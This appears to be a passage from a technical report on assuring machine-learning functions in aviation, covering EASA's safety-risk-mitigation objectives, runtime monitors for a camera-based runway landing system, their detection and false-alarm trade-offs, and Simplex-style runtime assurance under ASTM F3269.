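Their coverage of learning assurance would be good but incomplete, because they would still struggle to show that the images represent every background behind a runway. Their coverage of explainability would also be incomplete. The system's uncertainty estimates and validity flags help with the monitoring objectives, but it may remain unclear why the network misplaces a particular corner. Criticality also supports the need for risk mitigation, because a false glide path can contribute to a hazardous failure condition.

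The system is only Level 1A, which is a reason to require less mitigation, but this should carry little weight here because a pilot following wrong guidance close to the ground has little time to notice the error. If the product is new, there is no in-service experience to consider. Flight tests provide useful evidence of performance, but a few aircraft flown by test crews will not encounter the range of airfields, weather and pilots that a fleet does over several years.

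SRM therefore seems necessary. The design's conventional software already provides part of it, since it can disable the output and tell the pilot to abandon the landing. Recovery depends on the pilot, who flies only by day and in clear weather and so can normally see the runway. This arrangement is not the "traditional backup system" that EASA describes, but EASA's list is not exhaustive. The applicant would have to show that pilots notice a problem and recover in the time available.

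Plausible errors are harder to detect. Suppose the network mistakes a taxiway for the runway beside it. If the image is clear, the shape is plausible and successive frames are consistent, the error could pass checks on image quality, confidence and consistency. A conventional function could compare the calculated position with satellite navigation and the runway's stored coordinates, and remove the guidance if they do not match. This would catch this particular error by using information the network does not have. However, it would need a second source of position, and the camera is the only external sensor in EASA's example system.

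Connecting the system to an autopilot would strengthen the case for SRM, because the AI level and the severity of the failure conditions would probably both rise. It could also take the network past the limit on criticality, a problem that SRM cannot solve.

### How SafeOPS answered the two objectives

SafeOPS, a European research project on air traffic control, developed a machine-learning tool that predicts go-arounds, then compared its work with EASA's objectives. In a go-around, an aircraft breaks off its approach and climbs away. *Guidelines on Decision Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Beller, Humm and colleagues, 2022) reports that this happens about 3 times in every 1,000 approaches in Europe. Controllers usually learn of a go-around when the pilot reports it or they see the aircraft climbing. If another aircraft has just taken off on a conflicting route, they have to separate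 the two quickly. The tool would warn controllers earlier so they could plan for the go-around.

In response to SRM-01 and SRM-02, Beller and colleagues reported that they had not analysed mitigation because the project had not yet defined all the activities under the other building blocks. They expected mitigation to be a valuable part of the system when it first entered service, while data on usability and safety accumulated.

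That response follows EASA's order of work and was probably the only honest one at that stage. The team had not carried out a full system safety assessment, an information security assessment or an ethics assessment, and mitigation could not have replaced them. The team had also not investigated the tool's reliability thoroughly, so it had no basis for deciding how much protection to provide. It expects mitigation at first release because the tool is novel, not because it identified a gap in coverage. That reasoning is closer to EASA's general argument for caution than to the wording of SRM-01.

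The tool also shows that passivation can be easy even when monitoring is hard. If the tool fails, controllers can stop using it and return to their current procedures. But a monitor cannot quickly detect a wrong prediction, because the outcome is known only when the aircraft lands or goes around. Go-arounds are so rare that a broken tool that never predicted one would still be right on about 997 of every 1,000 approaches, and its outputs would look normal.

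In their risk analysis, Beller and colleagues also found that controllers might issue a clearance because they were too confident that an approaching aircraft would land, though they thought this highly unlikely. An output monitor would not prevent this when the prediction was reasonable, because even when a predicted 95% chance of landing is correct, 1 in 20 such aircraft will go around on average. In these cases, protection has to come from how controllers use the prediction.

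### From Issue 1 to Proposed Issue 03

The two objectives barely changed between 2021 and 2024. SRM-01 in Issue 2 does little more than replace "if" with "whether" in the Issue 1 wording, which Beller and colleagues reproduced. Issue 1 covered only Level 1 systems, which assist a person, but Issue 2 extended the objectives to systems that can select and carry out actions themselves.

In November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, the first step towards turning this guidance into formal rules. It contains proposed detailed specifications, called DS.AI, with means of compliance and guidance. EASA presents them as a response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act, and expects them to maintain the current level of safety.

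The proposal includes SRM, but less prominently. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) lists AI assurance, human factors and ethics as areas of focus. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists safety risk mitigation as an element of the framework, and reports that the proposal at first limits the criticality of AI systems and bars continuous learning in safety-related ones. Issue 2's cautious approach therefore seems to have carried over, but neither article establishes whether SRM-01 and SRM-02 keep their wording or conditions.

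Comments on the proposal closed on 10 March 2026, according to EASA's consultation list. In July, the list did not include the second proposal, which would apply the framework to individual areas of aviation.

EASA then released proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. EASA describes it as the last concept paper planned under its current roadmap, so later changes to SRM will probably come through rulemaking. In its paper for the September conference of Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA still described both Issue 03 and NPA 2025-07 as proposals, so Issue 2 was still the latest finished version of the Concept Paper.

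*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog article published the day after the release, reports two changes that would be important for mitigation. It describes the SRM block as a way to manage the dangers of advanced automation that runs with little or no direct human oversight. It also describes a new concept, net safety benefit, which can lower an application's required assurance level by one if the application makes operations demonstrably safer.

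Both reports need to be confirmed against EASA's text, because the article covers only the foreword and introduction of a 239-page document and describes SRM in a single phrase. EASA's announcement of Issue 03 mentions neither change. The agency's September paper comes a little closer to one of them. It acknowledges that some AI applications provide a demonstrable safety benefit, either by reducing existing risks or by allowing improvements that conventional methods could not achieve, but it does not connect this benefit to a lower assurance level.

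If the SRM block now applies only to advanced automation, the landing system's developers could no longer use it to offset partial coverage by adding a monitor and backup. They would have to meet the objectives in full, persuade EASA to accept the gap, or claim credit for the monitor and backup elsewhere in the safety assessment. Alternatively, the article may have picked out the most striking use of the block, since Issue 03 introduces Level 3 systems, which have the greatest need for mitigation. This explanation seems more likely because the article also reports that EASA regards exhaustive verification of learned behaviour as impossible, a difficulty that affects a Level 1 network as much as a Level 3 one.

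Net safety benefit would be a separate allowance from SRM, giving an applicant credit for the accidents that the learned function prevents when it works. Under SRM, the applicant adds protection for when the function fails. A landing aid, for example, might prevent many poor approaches at small airfields that have no radio-based landing system, but an assurance level based only on the aid's failures would not account for this benefit. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the reduction in assurance level is never available for the most catastrophic failure conditions and never takes the level below a defined floor, and an EASA governance board would judge each case.

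Even a one-level reduction could have a large effect. A function on a large aeroplane that can cause a hazardous failure condition normally requires level B, which Issue 2 excludes for machine learning. The reduction would bring it to level C, the highest that EASA accepts. The final text will determine whether hazardous conditions qualify and whether the limit stays the same in Issue 03. The reduction would also be hard to reconcile with the rule in Issue 2 that no item in an AI/ML constituent may have its assurance level lowered.

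In the September paper, EASA says that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations". A lower assurance level is compatible with that only if the expected benefit is real and at least as large as the risk from the weaker evidence. The applicant would have to demonstrate the benefit before the system had much service history, and without fully conclusive evidence of how the model behaves. A monitor and backup would not demonstrate the benefit, though they could limit the harm if it failed to appear.

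## Runtime monitors and what they can detect

A monitor and backup limit harm only if the monitor detects a wrong output in time. A runtime monitor checks a component's inputs, internal state or outputs during operation and flags probable errors. Its detection rate is the share of wrong outputs it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs it flags. Both rates matter because a monitor that flagged every output would catch every error but leave the pilot without guidance.

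Monitors differ in what they observe and what they predict. One monitor on the landing system might observe the aircraft's bank angle and predict whether the system is still inside its ODD. Another might observe the runway corners that the network has marked and predict whether they are wrong. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, sort monitors into three categories on this basis:

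| Category | What the monitor observes | What an alarm means | Example in the landing system |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD monitor | Mainly other sensors on the aircraft | The conditions are outside the ODD | The aircraft banks at 15° when the limit is 10° |
| Out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor | The input, before the model processes it | The input is unlike the training data | The image is brighter than almost every training image |
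| Out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor | The model's internal values or its output | The output is probably wrong | No real runway could have corners in these positions |

Dario and colleagues define OOD monitoring more narrowly than usual. They class many published "out-of-distribution" methods as OMS monitors because those methods use the model's internal values, where an odd pattern could come from a strange input or from the model processing an ordinary one incorrectly.

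### Checks on operating conditions

An ODD monitor usually compares measurements with fixed limits. The one that Dario and colleagues built for runway images accepts an image only if the aircraft is between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, on a path that descends at 2.2° to 3.8° and lies within 4° of the centreline. It also requires roll and yaw to be within 10° either way and pitch to be between 0° and 8° nose down. On a real aircraft, satellite navigation could supply the position, and inertial sensors could supply the attitude.

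These checks suit the existing software standards, since engineers can trace each limit from its requirement to its code and tests.

However, an ODD monitor checks only the conditions that the aircraft measures. The ODD in this experiment also required clear daylight, good weather and a fully visible runway, but the monitor checked none of these because the dataset had no information about them. The network can also fail when every measurement is within its limits.

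### Inputs unlike the training data

Out-of-distribution (OOD) monitors compare the current input with the training data. Dario and colleagues used a simple version that measures four properties of each image: brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edge detail. They fitted a statistical distribution to each property across the training images and set limits that cut off the extremes, such as the outermost 1%. The monitor flags any new image with at least one property outside its limits.

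This method can detect a change in appearance, such as fog or camera noise. It is less suited to detecting a change in content, such as a type of runway marking that was absent from the training images, because the brightness and edges may stay much the same. Detecting new content takes a more complex method, such as an autoencoder, which is a network that learns to compress and rebuild the training images. It tends to rebuild unfamiliar images poorly, so the monitor can treat a large rebuilding error as a warning.

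It is also hard to decide where the training distribution ends. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) gives the example of a runway image with an eagle in one corner. If no training image contained an eagle, the image is strictly out of distribution, yet a good model should handle it easily.

Changes in brightness also leave no natural boundary between "familiar" and "unfamiliar" images, so someone has to choose one and defend the choice. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened a standard set of small photographs in steps, and an image classifier's accuracy fell from 94% on the originals to 80%, 55% and then 38%.

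### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

An unusual input does not always lead to a wrong output. In the same set of photographs, the classifier still recognised a cat at the brightest setting. An OOD monitor would reject that image and discard a correct answer. The classifier also labelled an unaltered photograph of a frog as a ship. An OOD monitor would accept that image because nothing about it is unusual.

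Both cases could occur in the landing system. Fresh snow around an airport might make the image unlike any in training while leaving the runway's corners clearly visible. On a sunny day at a typical airport, the network might mark a taxiway instead of the runway.

Guérin and colleagues measured how much this difference matters by simulating a perfect OOD detector. They tested two network designs on three image datasets, each combined with nine kinds of unusual input, for a total of 54 scenarios. Because they knew which images came from outside the original dataset, they could reject exactly those and count the classifier's remaining errors. When the unusual images showed objects that the classifier had no label for, the perfect detector caught less than 93% of errors in at least half of the scenarios. It did worse on images that the researchers had blurred, brightened or altered to fool the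 classifier, where it also rejected many correct answers.

These results are a best case for this approach because real detectors are not perfect. Guérin and colleagues also compared six existing monitors and found that their ranking depended on whether they were scored on detecting unusual inputs or wrong outputs. An applicant should therefore be wary of a monitor whose only published results are for OOD detection. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set a monitor's alarm threshold, likewise defines a good monitor as one that rejects wrong predictions and accepts correct ones, regardless of how familiar the input is.

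### Confidence and uncertainty estimates

The simplest way to detect wrong outputs is to reject any whose confidence score from the model is below a threshold. This misses some errors because a network can give a wrong output a high score, especially on unfamiliar inputs.

Valentin's thesis, published online in 2024, proposes a set of tests for deciding when to trust a network's uncertainty estimates. Its example is a network that estimates an aircraft's sideways offset and heading relative to a runway from a camera image.

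The first requirement is calibration. Across many images, the network's 90% range for the offset should contain the true offset at least 90% of the time. For safety, the ranges can be somewhat too wide but not too narrow.

A network can look well calibrated overall even if its ranges are too wide by day and dangerously narrow at dusk. Valentin therefore repeats the test on subgroups, such as images from one time of day. With a 10% tolerance, each subgroup needs about 10,000 samples to keep the chance of failing a perfectly calibrated network below 1%. An applicant who tested every combination of five times of day and ten distance bands would need about half a million images.

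These tests cover only conditions the developers have sampled. For other inputs, Valentin redefines "in distribution" in terms of performance. An input qualifies if it has a true answer and if models from the same training process, with different random starting points or designs, give similar answers and well-calibrated uncertainties. Under this definition, the eagle does not put an input out of distribution as long as the models agree.

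Valentin turns the definition into conditions that should hold whenever a monitor accepts an input:

- The input contains all the information needed for the answer.
- The model extracts that information correctly.
- The model combines it correctly, even if the combination is new.
- The answer is stable across the different models.
- The uncertainty is well calibrated.

Developers should also avoid tuning the monitor on examples labelled as unusual, because it might then detect only examples of those kinds.

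The fourth condition suggests a practical monitor that runs several separately trained models on the same image and raises an alarm if their answers differ too much. Disagreement is good evidence of a problem, since at most one of several conflicting answers can be right. Agreement is weaker evidence that the answers are right, because models of the same design may go wrong in the same way, and some output functions push every model to the same extreme value when the input is strange. Valentin suggests building the models from different kinds of layer, but only as a conjecture.

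Another potential failure is feature collapse, in which a network gives a new kind of input almost the same internal representation as a familiar one. A monitor that reads those internal values then has nothing unusual to detect. To test for this, Valentin proposes retraining without the images that have the largest and smallest 10% of offsets. No more than 2% of the results for the withheld images should then fall within the range that contains 98% of the results for the training images.

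The thesis also covers adversarial attacks, in which someone slightly alters an input to cause a large error. It argues that certification needs to address them only where an attacker is plausible, and that restricting access to the model, its data and the camera is often more practical than a mathematical defence.

### Geometric plausibility checks

A plausibility check compares the output with something that engineers know independently, such as the dimensions of the runway. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, adapted a technique that satellite navigation receivers use to find faulty signals, called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). Their check has four steps:

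1. The network estimates where the four runway corners are in the image and how uncertain each position is.
2. Conventional software finds the aircraft pose that best fits those corners and the runway's known dimensions.
3. The software calculates where the corners would appear from that pose and measures how far the network's corners are from them.
4. It divides each difference by the network's uncertainty, then squares and adds the results. If the total is above a threshold, it rejects the output.

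The four corners provide eight coordinates, but the pose has only six unknowns (three for position and three for orientation), so two spare measurements are available for the check. If the errors match the stated uncertainties and there is no fault, the total follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, and the chance that it exceeds a value x is e^(−x/2). A threshold of 7.8 therefore gives a false-alarm rate of 2%. Raising the threshold to 23 reduces the rate to 1 in 100,000 but also allows larger faults to go undetected.

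In one test image, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No aircraft position was consistent with all four corners, so the check flagged the output. Valentin and colleagues then introduced the same error artificially across their validation images, and the totals were clearly separate from those for normal outputs. The result is encouraging but covers only one kind of fault.

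The check also depends on the network's uncertainty estimates. The system raises needless alarms if they are too small and misses faults if they are too large. Valentin and colleagues found that their estimates were slightly too small and suggested increasing them by about 20% for safety-critical use.

A more basic weakness is that all four corners can be consistently wrong, for example when the network mistakes a taxiway for the runway. If the predicted corners match how the runway would look from some other position, the fit is almost perfect and the check passes. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the method gets worse as the corner errors become more correlated, and that it cannot detect perfectly correlated errors.

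Even when the check passes, the position may be some way off, because a small enough fault goes unnoticed. Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, calculate how far off it could be. Their protection level is a bound on the position error that holds with a stated probability even if there is an undetected fault:

protection level = g · λ + k · σ

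Here σ is the normal uncertainty of the position, and k depends on how much risk the application allows. The number λ describes the largest misfit a fault could produce while still being too likely to pass the check. The number g converts that misfit into a position error, assuming the most damaging fault. If the protection level is above the alert limit, which is the largest position error allowed for the operation, the system declares its guidance unavailable.

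In simulations of an aircraft 1 km from the runway, using the runway's four corners gave a protection level of more than 400 metres along the runway. Using 20 points on the runway instead reduced it to about 32 metres. At 2 km, taking the aircraft's orientation from another sensor reduced the protection level along the runway from over 700 metres to under 140, and the vertical and sideways levels from between 24 and 52 metres to about 6 and 2.5 metres.

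The guarantee holds only if the assumed fault rate is right. Bruvik and colleagues assume that each point has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being faulty, independently of the others. Historical records support such figures for satellites, but no equivalent record exists for neural networks. With only four corners, the calculation also covers just one faulty corner at a time, but mistaking a taxiway for the runway would affect all four.

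### Earlier frames and other sensors

Conventional software can compare each output with earlier ones and flag implausible changes, such as an aircraft moving 50 metres sideways between two frames or a runway disappearing and reappearing. These checks need little computation and are easy to verify, but they don't detect an error that persists, such as one caused by glare throughout the approach.

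Comparing the network's output with another sensor, such as satellite navigation, can detect persistent errors. The other sensor doesn't have to be accurate enough to guide a landing, since even a coarse position would reveal that the network had chosen a taxiway 200 metres from the runway.

Landing is a favourable case because another sensor can measure the same quantity. Dario and colleagues point out that many vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to a neural network. Even in landing, the satellite check would be unavailable where satellite signals are poor or missing, and Bruvik and colleagues describe vision-based navigation as particularly promising in those conditions.

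### An early test on drone emergency landings

A monitor with a high detection rate does not necessarily make the whole system safer. *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2022) showed this with a system that chooses where a failing drone should land in a city. A neural network labels every pixel of a camera image as road, building, tree and so on. Conventional software then finds areas away from roads, cars and buildings, and ranks them. A monitor checks the areas in that order until it accepts one. If it rejects them all, the drone opens a parachute where it is.

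The researchers tested three techniques. The first reruns the network at full resolution around the chosen area, because the network normally works on a reduced image to save time. The second also rejects an area if the network gives similar scores to a safe label and an unsafe one. The third, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the network repeatedly with parts of it randomly switched off and measures uncertainty by how much the results vary.

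They used 70 images, first unaltered and then with each of five simulated problems. For each image, they calculated how hazardous the final landing area really was on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column below shows how much the monitor reduced that hazard on average:

| Images | Techniques | Unsafe areas rejected | Safe areas rejected | Reduction in hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Full resolution | 81.6% | 10.5% | 0.144 |
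| Unaltered | All three | 91.2% | 20.9% | 0.132 |
| Shifted pixels | Full resolution | 69.5% | 14.1% | 0.134 |
| Shifted pixels | All three | 82.1% | 26.7% | 0.053 |
| Motion blur | Full resolution | 94.1% | 50.5% | 0.026 |
| Changed brightness | Full resolution | 86.3% | 16.5% | 0.144 |
| Changed brightness | Full resolution and undecided labels | 93.0% | 25.1% | 0.164 |

On images with shifted pixels, adding the other two techniques caught more unsafe areas but removed more than half of the safety benefit. Each false alarm sends the drone to a lower-ranked area or leaves it with the parachute, which may be worse. A more cautious monitor did better only on images with changed brightness. Monte Carlo dropout added little, which the researchers thought might be because their network had only two layers suited to the technique. It also increased the monitoring time on unaltered images from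 about 2 seconds to about 35.

With only 70 images, small differences such as 0.144 against 0.132 may be due to chance. The larger differences are less likely to be, and they show why a monitor needs testing as part of the system it protects.

Later in 2022, members of the same group proposed three measures for doing this. Safety gain is the benefit from the errors a monitor catches, residual hazard is the danger from those it misses, and availability cost is the loss from correct outputs it rejects. The three-person team from the drone study then worked with Dario and Chenevier to apply these measures to landing.

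### Three monitors combined on runway images

Dario and colleagues trained YOLOv5-n, a small object-detection network, to draw a box around the runway in an image. Their data came from LARD, a public collection of landing images. The researchers kept the 64% of its 12,212 synthetic training images that were inside the ODD they had defined. They trained the network on 6,410 images of 22 runways and validated it on 1,458 images of 5 other runways.

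The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 further runways, including some outside the ODD. The researchers counted the network as wrong on an image if it missed the runway, or if the overlap between its box and the runway's true box was less than 70% of their combined area. The usual threshold is 50%, which is less strict. Without a monitor, the network was wrong on 20.2% of the images.

They then applied the three categories of monitor in sequence. The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude, and the OOD monitor checked the four image properties. The OMS monitor used values from one of the network's last layers. During training, the researchers grouped the values from correct detections and drew a multidimensional box around each group. In operation, the monitor flags a detection whose values fall outside all the boxes. They left out incorrect detections because Guérin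 and colleagues had found that including them makes the boxes too large. In that earlier work, leaving them out raised the average detection rate from 75% to 77%.

The first three columns of figures below are percentages of all test images. The last is the error rate among the images that the monitors accepted, which follows from the other figures:

| Monitors | Errors caught (safety gain) | Errors missed (residual hazard) | Correct outputs rejected (availability cost) | Error rate among accepted images |
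|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9% |
| OMS | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1% |
| ODD and OOD | 7.4 | 12.7 | 27.5 | 19.5% |
| ODD and OMS | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 17.6% |
| OOD and OMS | 7.1 | 13.1 | 20.2 | 18.0% |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors caught nearly half of the errors, but they also rejected 40.8% of all images. Rejecting that many images at random would have caught 40.8% of the errors, so an output that passed all three monitors was only slightly more likely to be correct than one from the network alone. The OMS monitor was the most selective, catching about 20% of the errors while rejecting 10.6% of the images.

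Dario and colleagues conclude that the three categories complement each other, because the combined gain is close to the sum of the separate gains. This is weak evidence, since monitors that rejected different images at random would show much the same pattern. The test also unfairly penalizes the ODD monitor, which is meant to reject images outside the ODD, by counting the ones that the network happened to get right as lost availability.

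A second experiment fits the idea of complementary monitors better. The researchers altered the test images with five kinds of corruption at three levels of severity. The ODD monitor could not help because the position and attitude data stayed the same, so they tested only the other two. These four cases, again as percentages of all images, show how much the results varied:

| Corruption | Wrong without a monitor | OOD: errors caught | OOD: correct outputs rejected | OMS: errors caught | OMS: correct outputs rejected |
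|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 24.2 | 8.9 | 31.1 | 5.0 | 7.6 |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6 | 6.0 | 13.4 | 6.2 | 10.8 |
| Light noise | 31.9 | 31.9 | 67.9 | 3.9 | 11.4 |
| Heavy noise | 81.6 | 81.6 | 18.4 | 4.7 | 8.5 |

On noisy images, the OOD monitor caught every error because it rejected almost every image. This is sensible under heavy noise, when the network is usually wrong, but under light noise 68% of the network's outputs were correct, and the monitor discarded those too. On images with medium frosted blur, it caught only about 16% of the errors.

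The OMS monitor caught only 6% of the errors under heavy noise. It relies on the network's internal values, which the noise also disturbs. Dario and colleagues therefore recommend removing clearly abnormal images first and using the OMS monitor on the rest.

The researchers chose simple monitors to illustrate their categories, tested them only on synthetic images and judged each image separately, so better designs may perform much better. They state that the availability they achieved is too low for safety-critical use.

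### Why most alarms can be false

Even a far better monitor can raise mostly false alarms if errors are rare. Suppose 1 output in 1,000 is wrong, and a monitor catches 95% of errors with a false-alarm rate of 2%. Among 100,000 outputs:

- 100 are wrong, of which the monitor flags 95 and misses 5;
- 99,900 are correct, of which the monitor flags 1,998;
- the monitor therefore raises 2,093 alarms, of which 95, or about 4.5%, are real.

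The monitor still makes the system much safer, cutting the error rate among the outputs it accepts from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20,000. It also reduces availability. If each output represents a whole landing, the pilot loses the guidance on about 1 landing in 48, nearly always when the guidance was correct.

The effect can be much worse if each output is for a single camera frame. With 100 frames per approach and independent false alarms, 87% of approaches would have at least one. False alarms in successive frames are likely to occur together, which would lower that figure. Designers can also make the system wait for several alarms in a row before acting, but it would then respond later to a real error.

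About 21 of every 22 alarms the crew received would be false. A pilot who has seen twenty false alarms has good reason to doubt the next one, but ignoring it would remove the monitor's protection, and obeying every alarm would mean abandoning many good landings. Dario and colleagues did not study how crews respond, so their measures leave out these effects. Switching automatically to a backup would avoid relying on the pilot's trust, but false alarms would still cause unnecessary switches.

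Improving the network makes this problem worse. If 1 output in 100,000 is wrong and the monitor stays the same, only about 1 alarm in 2,100 is real. For half the alarms to be real at the original error rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1%.

In the first runway experiment, about 38% of the OMS monitor's alarms were real, but only because the network was wrong on a fifth of the images. If the network were wrong on 1 in 1,000 images and the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about 1 alarm in 400 would be real.

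### Who assures the monitor

If a safety argument depends on a monitor, the applicant has to show that the monitor works. *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (2024), a report on work with the electric-aircraft manufacturer Volocopter, states that its monitor must be developed to strict aeronautical standards because the aircraft's safety depends on it.

That monitor uses RTLola, a formal language for writing rules about streams of sensor data. *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2020) describes how it works on DLR's research drones. Engineers write rules that describe hazardous situations and system failures. Software checks the rules for consistency and calculates the computing resources they need, then translates them into a circuit on a programmable chip. The method also formally guarantees that the monitor does not interfere with the drone's normal operation.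 According to *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft*, the rules stay stable during development, but each stage needs its own connection between the monitor and the rest of the system. The team therefore added a software layer that handles those connections and leaves the monitor's core unchanged.

Rules like these work well for altitude, speed or a sudden jump in position. Nobody has a short list of rules for recognizing a runway in an image, which is why developers use neural networks to do it. For the same reason, many monitors for vision systems are also learned from data.

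A learned monitor raises the same questions about data, generalisation and explainability as the network it checks, and a second learned monitor checking the first would raise them again. The safety argument eventually has to rest on something that engineers can verify without another learned monitor.

Many monitors are partly learned. The OOD monitor in the runway study is a set of simple comparisons, so engineers could verify its code under existing standards, but its limits come from the training images, so poor images would produce poor limits. The geometric check uses conventional mathematics, but whether an error counts as large depends on uncertainties that the network supplies. An applicant who calls such a monitor "conventional" would still need to assure the learned part.

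The detection rate is also difficult to measure because the test must include many network errors. If the network is wrong once in 1,000 images, a test with 100,000 images provides only about 100 errors. If the monitor catches 95 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is about 89% to 98%. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than 1 error in 1,000, the applicant would need to test it on about 3,000 errors with no misses, which would require about 3 million images.

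Developers can create errors artificially, as Valentin and colleagues did by moving the end of the runway, but the result applies only to errors of that kind. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, warns that a monitor's detection rate may vary between threats and recommends testing the monitor against every threat that the safety analysis identifies. The OOD monitor in the runway study caught all the errors under heavy noise but only about one in six under medium frosted blur, so averaging the two rates would give the safety assessment a figure that is wrong for both conditions.

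## Handing control from a learned function to a trusted backup

In runtime assurance, a trusted monitor checks an untrusted function and hands control to a trusted backup before the aircraft crosses a safety limit. The design allows for the time the backup needs to prevent harm. If the backup needs two seconds to straighten an aircraft that is drifting towards the edge of a taxiway, an alarm at the edge comes too late, however reliable the monitor is. Runtime assurance is the most complete form of the monitoring, passivation and recovery that EASA lists under SRM-02.

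### The Simplex architecture

Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the design to the Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues proposed for control systems in 1998. Sha applied it to aerospace in 2001 and described the principle as using simplicity to control complexity. It has four parts:

- The untrusted function does the work in normal conditions. It may perform very well, but its developers cannot produce the evidence that its role would normally require.
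- The monitor checks whether the function, or the aircraft it controls, is heading for an unsafe condition.
- The switch passes on commands from one source at a time.
- The backup may be slower or less efficient than the untrusted function, but its developers can verify that it keeps the system safe.

For example, a neural network might steer an aircraft smoothly along a taxiway while its backup can only brake.

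This approach suits machine learning because the safety argument does not depend on explaining how the network reaches its outputs. If the other three parts work, the network could output anything and the aircraft would still stay within its limits. Engineers can write requirements for those parts, trace the requirements to code and test the parts in the usual way.

### Recoverable states and the time to switch

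An aircraft can still be within its limits when it is too late for the backup to keep it there. The switch therefore has to act while the aircraft is in the recoverable set, which contains the states from which the backup can keep it safe. A state includes speed and direction as well as position.

Suppose an aircraft must stay within 10 m of a taxiway's centreline and is drifting sideways at 1 m/s. The monitor needs 0.2 s to detect the problem and switch to the backup, which then takes 2 s to stop the drift at a constant deceleration.

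1. During the monitor's delay, the aircraft drifts 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 m.
2. The backup slows the drift from 1 m/s to zero. The average speed is 0.5 m/s, so the aircraft drifts another 1 m.
3. Together these use 1.2 m, so the monitor must start to act by 8.8 m, and the backup must be in control by 9 m.

At 9.5 m the aircraft is still on the pavement, but the backup could not stop the drift before 10.5 m.

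For a limit L, a sideways speed v, a delay t and a deceleration a (here 0.5 m/s²), the latest trigger point is

L − v·t − v²/(2a)

| Sideways speed | Backup must be in control by | Monitor must start to act by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 9.75 m | 9.65 m |
| 1 m/s | 9.0 m | 8.8 m |
| 2 m/s | 6.0 m | 5.6 m |
| 3 m/s | 1.0 m | 0.4 m |

The distance needed to stop grows with the square of the speed, so a monitor that always switched to the backup at 8.8 m would act far too late for an aircraft drifting at 2 m/s. At slightly more than 3 m/s, the aircraft is already beyond recovery when it leaves the centreline.

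The calculation also assumes that the drift speed stays constant during the delay, but the network is still steering and may increase it. If the network accelerates the drift at 0.5 m/s², the aircraft drifts 0.21 m before the switch and 1.21 m after it, which moves the trigger point back to about 8.6 m. If the measured position can be wrong by half a metre, the trigger point has to move further back, to about 8.1 m.

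### What ASTM F3269 requires

The standards organisation ASTM International has standardised this pattern as F3269. According to NASA, the standard grew out of the agency's work on ground collision avoidance, geofences (virtual boundaries) and forced landings for small drones. The US Federal Aviation Administration heard about that work, and an ASTM working group set out to capture the concept. The first edition appeared in 2017 and was replaced by *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), or F3269-21, which ASTM lists as active. It mainly covers drones, though it may also suit some crewed aircraft and ground systems.

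ASTM calls the untrusted part the complex function and the backup the recovery function. It adds a fifth part, the input manager, which checks data before the monitor or backup uses it. For instance, it would mark a compass heading outside 0 to 360 degrees as invalid.

| ASTM's term | Meaning | In the taxiing example |
|---|---|---|
| Predefined bounds | Limits that the system must never cross | 10 m from the centreline |
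| Safety monitor trigger threshold | The point at which the monitor selects a backup | 8.8 m at a drift of 1 m/s |
| Nominal region | Conditions inside the threshold, where the complex function has control | Less than 8.8 m |
| Recovery region | Conditions between the threshold and the bounds, where a backup has control | 8.8 m to 10 m |

After a switch, the backup may return the aircraft to the nominal region or keep it safe in the recovery region. ASTM accepts both outcomes. If the aircraft crosses the predefined bounds, the runtime assurance system has failed.

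The mandatory requirements, which ASTM marks with "shall", include the following. The designer must:

- develop the monitor, switch, backup and input manager to the assurance level that the safety assessment calls for;
- quantify every delay from sensor input to completed recovery;
- prevent harmful jolts when control passes from one source to another;
- give the backup only trusted data, and make sure its output is available when the monitor selects it;
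- detect and handle failures of the monitor, switch, backup and input manager;
- determine where the system provides protection, and use it only there.

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), which marks its changes from the 2017 edition, shows that the earlier text included four delays in the recovery time: processing the inputs, making the decision, activating the backup and completing the manoeuvre. In the taxiing example, the first three take 0.2 s and the manoeuvre takes 2 s.

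The area of protection is what ASTM calls coverage. For each monitor M and recovery function R, the designer finds the set D of operating points where engineers can assure that it works. Coverage is then

(D_R1 ∪ D_R2 ∪ …) ∩ (D_M1 ∪ D_M2 ∪ …)

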